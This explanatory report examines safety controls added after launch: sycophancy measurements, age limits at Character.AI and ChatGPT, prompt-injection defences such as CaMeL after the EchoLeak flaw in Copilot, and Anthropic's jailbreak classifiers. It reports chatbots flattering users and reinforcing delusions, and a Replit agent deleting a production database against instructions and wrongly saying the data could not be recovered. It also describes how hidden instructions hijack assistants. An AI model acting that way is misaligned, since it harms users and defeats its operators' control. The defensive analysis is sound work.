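Tests published in 2026 suggest that OpenAI reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT itself, using long conversations with simulated users. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced fewer delusions. Klem and Peters give the average intensity of its flattery as 0.78 out of 3, down from 1.66 for GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* still found substantial bad behavior in the updated models. It also found that a model reached through the same programming interface behaved in the opposite way two months later, so a company can't rely on a single test before launch.

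Klem and Peters tested four newer chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.3. They generally found more sycophancy in the consumer versions than in the same models reached through programming interfaces, though DeepSeek was much less likely to side with both parties in its consumer version. Most published studies of sycophancy use the programming interfaces, so they may underestimate how much sycophancy the public encounters.

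*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский from November 2026, describes a Stanford study that repeated the original tests for 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in newer models, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy. This result covers the models as a group, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

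Anthropic's experience suggests that having an early test for sycophancy doesn't guarantee that a company will prevent it either. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, four years after Anthropic first built a test for the problem. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

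## Age limits added to chatbots that children already used

OpenAI could make ChatGPT less flattering without knowing anything about its users, but to enforce an age limit, a company must first find out which users are children. Character.AI began doing this three years after it launched on the web in September 2022. Its service, which added a mobile app in May 2023, lets people talk to AI characters, many created by other users and some based on celebrities or figures from children's television. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company and its two founders, says that new users entered a birthdate and that the company did nothing to check it until late 2025.

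### Character.AI's changes

The complaint describes four rounds of changes, largely from the company's own announcements.

| Announced | Change | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | A pop-up sends users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line. Altered models make suggestive content less likely for minors. A notice appears after an hour of use. | Megan Garcia sued the same day over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. |
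| December 12, 2024 | Minors can talk only to characters that staff have reviewed, and can't create public ones. | Two families sued in Texas three days earlier. |
| March 25, 2025 | Parents can see how long a teenager spends with each of their top characters, but not what they discuss. | The earlier lawsuits were pending. |
| October 29, 2025 | Under-18s lose open-ended chat by November 25. | Three more families sued in September. |

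Garcia alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn her son into a sexual and emotionally dependent relationship and echoed his suicidal thoughts. The company must have started work on the first changes before she filed her lawsuit, because retraining models takes more than a day, although the timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted them. The last change followed pressure from officials as well as families. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to major AI companies about children's safety, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, also attributes the ban to lawsuits and regulatory pressure.

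Almost all the evidence about whether these changes worked consists of failures. The Kentucky Attorney General cites complaints that users, including a minor, sent to the company in 2025, and argues that effective controls would have prevented the interactions they described. The public version of the legal complaint omits most of the details. Even with those details, a few failures among millions of users would show only that the controls were imperfect. To learn whether the controls helped, the company would have to compare how often minors encountered harmful material before and after each change.

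Three days after the announcement, a journalist reported that teenagers could stop the parental reports by changing the email address on their account. They could also open a new account with a false birthdate, which would bypass every control in the table that applied only to minors.

To enforce the 2025 ban, Character.AI needed a way to identify minors who had lied about their age. Futurism's *Scratch That* describes an in-house tool that analyzes users' chats. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about how the company would verify ages. In a *60 Minutes* investigation broadcast that December, researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide help message. They did this after the company announced its changes, but perhaps before the ban was fully in force,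 because the company phased out minors' access over several months, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

Almost a year later, in October 2026, a coalition of attorneys general told a court that minors could get around the ban and that it didn't cover Stories, a feature in which users set up scenarios for characters to act out (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They also objected that the ban was voluntary, so the company or a new owner could reverse it. The company could just as easily have dropped a voluntary limit that it had built in from the start, so this weakness didn't result from adding the ban after release.

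### Who was affected and what it cost

By March 13, 2025, people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts, and more than 2.1 million of those, about 10%, had a declared age under 18. The real share was probably higher, because children had more reason than adults to lie about their age. These figures count every account ever created, so they don't show how many minors were using the service when the ban began.

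In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which some families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, without disclosing the terms. Kentucky, one of the states investigating Character.AI, sued the company that same month. The other states were still negotiating safety terms with it when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the service if no buyer wanted to keep it running.

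Character.AI spent more on computing than it earned, so its accounts don't support blaming its bankruptcy on adding safety controls late. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that it would have lost money even without legal bills. The legal trouble made those losses harder to survive, because lawsuits and regulators put off investors.

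The ban's effect on the business is unclear. Monthly subscription revenue reached a record $2.8 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban was due to take effect. But the company had increased its marketing, so subscriptions might have grown faster without the ban. Kentucky's complaint puts monthly users at over 20 million, while the chief executive's bankruptcy declaration puts them at about 12 million. Rijo points out that the declaration doesn't date its figure. If the number did fall by 8 million, the loss of declared minors could explain only about a quarter of the drop, assuming they made up 10% of monthly users. The rest could be minors posing as adults, adults who left for other reasons, or a difference in how the two sources counted.

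### Parental controls and age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI faced the same problem with a much larger and more general product. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can turn off some features and set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. These controls give parents more power than Character.AI's reports did, but they protect only teenagers whose parents set them up, and a teenager can still open a second account.

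OpenAI began introducing age prediction, which doesn't depend on parents, on January 20, 2026, five months after the lawsuit and more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Users who give an age under 18 when they sign up get the extra protections automatically. For everyone else, a model estimates whether the account probably belongs to a minor, using what OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* calls behavioral and account-level signals. Behavioral signals could include the hours when someone is active. If the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*.

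Age estimates can change as the system gathers more information, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may suddenly get the one for teenagers. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the account stays active and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Verification goes through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for an official identity document or a selfie video. ChatGPT removes the restrictions once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, but they stay in place for adults who don't want to hand over a document or a video.

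TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. Such complaints show that the system makes mistakes, but not how often. The rate matters a great deal because adults greatly outnumber minors. To use invented numbers, if 10% of 800 million users were minors, 720 million would be adults.

| | Lenient setting | Cautious setting |
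|---|---|---|
| Minors correctly identified | 90% | 95% |
| Adults wrongly classed as minors | 2% | 5% |
| Minors missed | 8 million | 4 million |
| Adults asked to prove their age | 14.4 million | 36 million |

The cautious setting halves the number of missed minors, but it places another 21.6 million adults in the version for teenagers. About a third of the users it classifies as minors are adults. Anyone judging such a system needs both error rates, because a company can improve one by letting the other get worse. OpenAI has been open about preferring to misclassify adults. When it announced the plan, it called the arrangement "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

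### Why age is hard to add late

A company that checks ages at launch can refuse to open an account until the person passes. A company that adds checks later already has millions of accounts with birthdates it can't trust, and has to decide how to handle them while people are using them. It can ask every user for proof of age, which burdens all the adults, or it can guess ages and ask only the users it suspects are children, which lets some children through.

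The attorneys general also believe that Character.AI probably recorded a significant amount of minors' data as adults' data between 2022 and 2025. Kentucky alleges that the company used people's conversations to improve its model without their consent. A new age check doesn't correct old records unless the company applies it to them, and correcting them doesn't undo any training on the conversations. The states wanted any buyer to train on chats only as far as users and parents had agreed, and they wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, lists effective age checks among the nine conditions.

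Proof of age requires more personal data, which is awkward to request from people who have already told a chatbot about their health or relationships. An identity document can attach a legal name to conversations they thought were anonymous. These problems would have been only slightly smaller at launch, because adults would still have had to show a document or their face, and some children would still have used a parent's document. But an existing user who refuses may lose features they rely on, which a new user would not.

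Waiting until after release to add an age limit has one technical advantage, because a model can then predict users' ages from their past behavior. OpenAI and Character.AI could use this method on longtime users because those users had left a long record. New accounts have no such record, so a company planning an age limit before launch would have to begin with stated ages or documents, and could add prediction only once people had used the product for a while.

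Age limits are harder to add once children are in the habit of using a chatbot. Character.AI's active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day between the announcement of the ban and its start. If minors used the service about as much as other users, this limit would have restricted the heaviest users but changed little for a typical teenager. The larger change came a few weeks later, when teenagers lost access to the characters altogether.

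### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

The best research on what happens when a company removes an intimate feature comes from a change to the companion app Replika. In early February 2023, Replika's chatbots began to refuse erotic role-play, which many users had made part of long-running romances. PC Gamer's reporter found no official announcement of the change (*A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*). Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, later confirmed that the app no longer allowed adult content. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who considered himself married to his chatbot after three years and found one day that it rebuffed him.

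De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the update as a natural experiment, a change they could study but did not control. They found that after the update, customers felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. This feeling predicted how much they mourned and how far they valued the new version below the old one. The researchers' experiments supported the same explanation. In further experiments, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

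Replika changed the app for everyone at once, so the natural experiment has no comparable group that kept the old version. The controlled experiments help with this, but people's answers about a loss in a study may differ from their reactions to a real one. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant With My Babies* describes a second study, which collected detailed written accounts from 29 people who used Replika as a romantic partner. Some reported emotional breakdowns when the update changed how their chatbots behaved. The group is too small to show how common such reactions were, but its youngest member was 16, so not all of Replika's romantic users were adults.

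If De Freitas and colleagues are right about what caused the distress, a company might reduce it by warning users first and by removing a feature without changing the rest of the chatbot's personality. Replika's users compared the change to a lobotomy, which suggests they noticed more than a missing feature. The same explanation fits the protests over GPT-4o, whose users lost a familiar personality.

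Replika's Google Play rating fell to 3.3 in PC Gamer's region after a surge of one-star reviews. In late March 2023, Replika restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February, but not for newer users. This kind of exemption spares people who have already formed habits and keeps new users from forming them. It would make no sense for an age limit, because the children who already use a chatbot are the ones the limit is supposed to protect. Character.AI could give its teenage users notice and a few weeks to adjust, but it couldn't exempt them from the limit.

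### Whether the companies could have known

Character.AI, like OpenAI, could argue that a company learns how people use a chatbot only after releasing it. Noam Shazeer, a Character.AI founder, described the company's approach in January 2023 as "really an experimental science", in which a company should "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". By this reasoning, an age limit designed in 2022 would have been based on guesses about dangers the company could discover only from real conversations.

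The Kentucky Attorney General replies that the founders had been warned. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model. According to the complaint, Google declined to release it because of unresolved safety concerns. In February 2022 they co-wrote a paper describing further safety work that such models needed, and Kentucky alleges that they launched Character.AI seven months later without doing that work. Asked in 2023 why Google had held LaMDA back, Shazeer, one of the founders, said that large companies worried about products "that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

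Worrying in general about a model that can say anything is different from foreseeing that a teenager might confide suicidal thoughts to a fictional character. Shazeer damaged the defense more when he predicted, in the same January 2023 interview in which he talked about experiments, that the product would be very helpful to people who were "lonely or depressed". He therefore expected vulnerable people to use it for comfort. Within weeks, and three months before Character.AI released its mobile app, the public reaction to Replika's update showed how attached people could become to a chatbot. Surprise might excuse the first months after the web launch, but Kentucky's list of changes begins more than two years after that launch.

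Character.AI could have limited children to reviewed characters from the first day, using the birthdates it already collected, without age prediction or identity documents. More than two million Americans had told it they were under 18, and these children would have had no earlier version to miss. Others would have lied about their age, as they did after 2024, but Character.AI did not protect even those who gave their real age in this way until December 2024.

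## Access limits added to assistants and agents already in use

An age limit controls who can use a chatbot. If an assistant can read email or change files, the company also has to control what the model can reach and do, because outsiders can influence it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant's CV with hidden text telling the employer's screening system to approve the applicant for an interview.

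The weakness arises because the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model in a single stream of text. The model predicts what should come next, and nothing in it reliably separates commands from material it is only supposed to read. Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form can run as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and David C thinks they may never have one.

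The history of SQL injection also shows the risk of waiting to add protections. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that made Copilot leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, put at risk whatever Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, including messages and confidential documents. Microsoft rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek.

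*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the repair from public records. Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft had made some initial changes by April and completed the fix in May, about four months after the report. During that time, customers were exposed to a flaw they didn't know about, though Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers didn't have to do anything, because Microsoft made the change on its own servers. Both companies published details on June 11.

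Copilot already had protection against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for prompt injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and browser rules limited where the answers could load content from. EchoLeak got past all three. The public accounts describe a repair that mostly strengthened these existing protections, which makes it closer to routine patching than to a retrofit. However, Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft also added options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside a customer's company in some situations. A customer who turns on such an option loses some useful answers, since Copilot may ignore an important outside email.

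Microsoft could have foreseen an attack of EchoLeak's type, though perhaps not its exact route. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Adding a filter or changing the design

A filter is easier to add after release than access limits are, because a company can put a classifier in front of an existing assistant without changing what the assistant does. The company must pay to run the classifier, which will also block some harmless material. But a classifier learns from known attacks, and an attacker can keep rewording a new attack until it gets through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

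Microsoft (2025) accepts that some injections will get past its classifiers. Where it can, it prefers designs that guarantee a particular attack will fail, such as blocking a known route for data to leave. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Such guarantees cover only the cases the designers thought of. Two of the three protections that EchoLeak bypassed were fixed rules, not classifiers.

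Microsoft was still adding protections more than a year after it fixed EchoLeak. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes another email filter and a new data loss prevention policy.

The alternative is to redesign the assistant so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions it takes. David C cites the simple rule that a model reading material from someone should have only that person's privileges. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let a stranger do. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have removed much of Copilot's appeal, because customers want an assistant that can combine outside email with internal files.

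### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a less drastic redesign. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison's explanation of the design comes down to five steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
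2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model that cannot use tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too.
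5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a security policy. For example, the policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

Hidden instructions in the email can't make the assistant forward the whole inbox, because the program was complete before the system opened the email and doesn't include that action. They could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The last two steps deal with this problem, which Willison's original proposal did not solve.

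Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent requests for approval can lead to the careless checking that Gartner warned about. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step after the company has paid for all the earlier ones. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs and asks the model to repair any step that would break a rule.

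### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialized ones. On 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the main agent's program continued without adjusting for the change.

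In a separate test with hidden instructions, CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. With GPT-4.1, the share fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. A company using GPT-5.5 would have completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and seen no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the newer model is safe, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

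The few attacks that still worked all succeeded because one agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to another agent, which then trusted the text. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data separately, which lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points. Without such a fix, a company that connects two secure assistants after release could end up with an insecure system.

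Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its security policies, so their results don't account for any tasks the policies would have blocked. Tests with the policies on suggest a larger loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with the policies off. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent became much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Both papers promote alternatives to CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version, so a carefully configured CaMeL might complete more than 29 of the tasks.

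CaMeL also uses more tokens, the small pieces of text by which model providers usually charge. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A filter that cleaned the material before the agent read it used about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent, but 2.67 times as many output tokens. The filter therefore cost less to run than CaMeL almost entirely because it used fewer input tokens.

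The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the program has to anticipate everything the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 retained 57% of its performance under the design and used 1.88 times as many tokens. The 57% figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, and the figure for a single attempt was 28%. An attacker could still use a fake button to send the agent down a path already in its program, and the extra checks the researchers tried did not reliably prevent this.

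These losses may overstate what a real product would give up. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that researchers usually compare a protected agent with one that can do anything without asking. Many commercial agents instead ask for a person's approval before any action with serious consequences. An agent that tracked where its data came from needed up to a third fewer approvals than an agent of that kind and completed just as many tasks.

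### Choosing what an agent should not do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted material an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it limits the agent | Main weakness |
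|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do anything its developers left off the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading untrusted material | An attacker can still change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Many tasks don't divide up this way |
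| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | The model that reads the text can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the untrusted data, as in CaMeL | An attacker can still change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It protects mainly against hostile text in the request itself |

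How much usefulness a product loses depends on what people do with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because the contents of a message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. For example, a request to tell regular collaborators about a vacation involves the same actions whatever their emails say. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because a model that can't see its search results can't tell whether they answer the question or it should search again.

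Some requests conflict directly with the principle. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the 10 tasks listed in a colleague's email, the assistant has to take instructions from the email. Kolluri and colleagues let the user approve the email once, after which the assistant can do all 10 tasks without asking again. This approach relies on the user to notice anything malicious in the email.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. A company planning a new product therefore has a reason to give its agent a narrower job. To do the same, a company that has already sold an assistant for any kind of office work would have to take functions away from its customers.

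### Replit's deleted database

Access limits also protect against an agent's own mistakes. Replit sells an agent that builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying the agent when it deleted his app's production database, which held live data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

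That instruction was only text for the model to read, and the agent's permissions still allowed the deletion. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was then using the same database for previews, testing and production. An agent building an app needs to change test data freely, and the shared database extended that access to live data.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him he couldn't. The app was a demonstration, but heise online says that it held real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

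Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. In a post quoted by NDTV, he wrote that the company had worked over the weekend to start separating development databases from production databases automatically. Replit also promised Lemkin a refund, improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

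Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit applied the separation to all new apps and that developers had to move changes into production by hand. Replit's documentation now says that every app has two databases and that the agent cannot modify the production one. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes in the development database, including deleted tables, to the production database. A user who publishes without checking could therefore still lose live data because of a change the agent made in development.

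Replit had less reason to be surprised than Microsoft did. Software teams commonly keep test and live data separate to guard against human mistakes, so Replit could have seen the danger of giving an agent write access to both without foreseeing a new kind of attack.

### What the late changes required

Customers hardly notice late changes like Microsoft's repair. The company ran the service on its own servers, so it could update every customer at once. Strengthening a filter also probably takes about as much work after release as before. The main drawback of waiting was the four months of exposure, which could have been very damaging if an attacker had found the flaw first.

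Replit had to change both permissions and how it stored data. It would have needed a second database for each app even if it had separated test and production data from the start, so only part of the work resulted from making the change after release. That part was probably largest for existing apps. A new app can start with an empty production database, but an old app may have test records and real customers' records in the same tables, and someone has to separate them. Replit hasn't published how many hours or how much money it spent on this work.

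Adding CaMeL to an existing assistant would take more work. The company would have to write security policies and describe the exact format of every tool's results, because the privileged model must write its program without seeing those results. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider these descriptions a modest, one-time job. The additional tokens and failed tasks would be a much larger burden over time, but a company that used CaMeL from the start would have them too. The harm specific to adding CaMeL late falls on customers who have come to rely on functions it removes. The studies of CaMeL can't measure that harm, because they use test tasks and have no existing customers.

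A more elaborate redesign can sometimes disrupt customers less than a simple restriction. The approval step in the earlier worked example would interrupt every process that sends mail unattended. A CaMeL policy that requires approval only when an address is unknown would let many of those processes run without interruption. Customers would have less to rebuild, although the company would spend more on engineering.

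## Filters placed around a finished model

The classifiers that protect Microsoft's Copilot look for hidden instructions. Companies also use classifiers to block answers that could help someone do serious harm, such as directions for making a chemical weapon. Researchers have measured these filters better than any other kind of late control, because they can test the same finished model with and without them.

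A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer requests its post-training taught it to refuse. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, are the most worrying kind, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need help with most of them.

### How the filters work

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a written list of what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the list for chemical weapons. The list prohibits help with producing or obtaining restricted chemicals and allows topics such as school chemistry, cooking and common medicines.

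A language model trained only to be helpful writes example requests and answers for the topics on the list. Software then translates and rewords them, sometimes in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results and on harmless requests. The input classifier checks what the user sends. The output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To change what the filters block, staff edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, but they don't have to retrain the main model.

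Including examples of allowed topics made the classifiers more than 40% better at stopping attacks, probably because the examples showed the boundary between allowed and forbidden topics.

### What the 2025 version achieved

Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it was impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then added more kinds of harmless examples, adjusted the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers.

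In automated tests of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of attempts on its own and more than 95% with the improved filters. The attempts included many of the most effective attacks known at the time, so the 14% doesn't mean that the model answered most harmful requests from ordinary users.

The filters refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this increase was not statistically significant. Chemists would have noticed the filters much more, because they wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Refusals also depend on how much a filter covers. Similar filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together wrongly refused about 1.7% of Claude.ai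 traffic.

Running the chemical-weapons filters added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs. The researchers calculated this by counting the tokens in 1,000 real exchanges and applying Anthropic's list prices. The average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so nearly all of the added cost came from checking inputs. The percentage could be quite different for another product, depending on its conversations and on how much cheaper its classifiers are than its main model.

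Sharma and colleagues also compared the filters with safety training, which is built into the model. A sample of attacks written by human testers succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% of the time against one with it. Adding both filters reduced the rate to 0.5%. In this test, the filters stopped far more attacks than safety training did. However, the test covered only one company's safety training, and the testers had written their attacks for a model that already had it.

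### How the 2026 version became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system. Anthropic first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. This caught answers that look harmless on their own, but it cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the computing required, the researchers had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a larger one. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything, so its false alarms use some extra computing but don't annoy users.

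The largest reduction in computation came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates as it writes. For one openly available model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

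| System | Running cost, relative to the older filters | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

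Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its filter adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Because Opus 4 is a large model, the same filter would probably add a higher percentage to the computing for a small one.

The refusal rate was very low, at 0.05% in a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Judging by the table, the improvement seems smaller, about a third, from 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the version without a probe.

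The evidence that the final system is safer than the earlier ones is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the older filters' rate, they would have found about four, and a difference that small could be partly luck. The researchers also changed the test questions and the rewards between some of the trials.

A service that spends $10 million a year on computing and handles 500 million requests would pay $2.37 million a year for filters at the 2025 rates and refuse an additional 1.9 million requests. At the 2026 rates, it would pay about $100,000 and refuse an additional 250,000. Waiting a year to add filters would have saved the company more than $2 million in running costs because the technology improved. This is the opposite of the usual claim that adding controls late costs more, although the service would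 have had no filter during that year.

These percentages don't include the cost of building the filters. Anthropic paid testers $95,000 for attacks on the prototype and $55,000 after a later public test, and its researchers' salaries must have cost far more. A company that rents a model from another developer usually can't build a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal calculations. It would have to use a separate classifier, which costs more to run, or rely on the developer's filters.

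### Updating a filter after a new attack

Determined attackers have defeated many filters and other defenses, some within hours of release. In a week-long public test of Anthropic's 2025 filters, five days passed before anyone got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not update the filters during the test, but in a real product it could update them as attacks appeared.

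In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well such updates could work. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of attack, had a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained a filter on the variations and on harmless requests. The update cut the success rate more than 240-fold for similar attacks and more than 15-fold for altered attacks that the filter had not been trained on. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Most of the benefit depended on the variations. When they retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the variations.

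The study used models that are now old and attacks that were already public. It also assumed a company would soon notice a successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn that quick updates may not be enough if a single answer could do great harm. Such updates work better against misuse that takes many conversations, because the company has time to respond.

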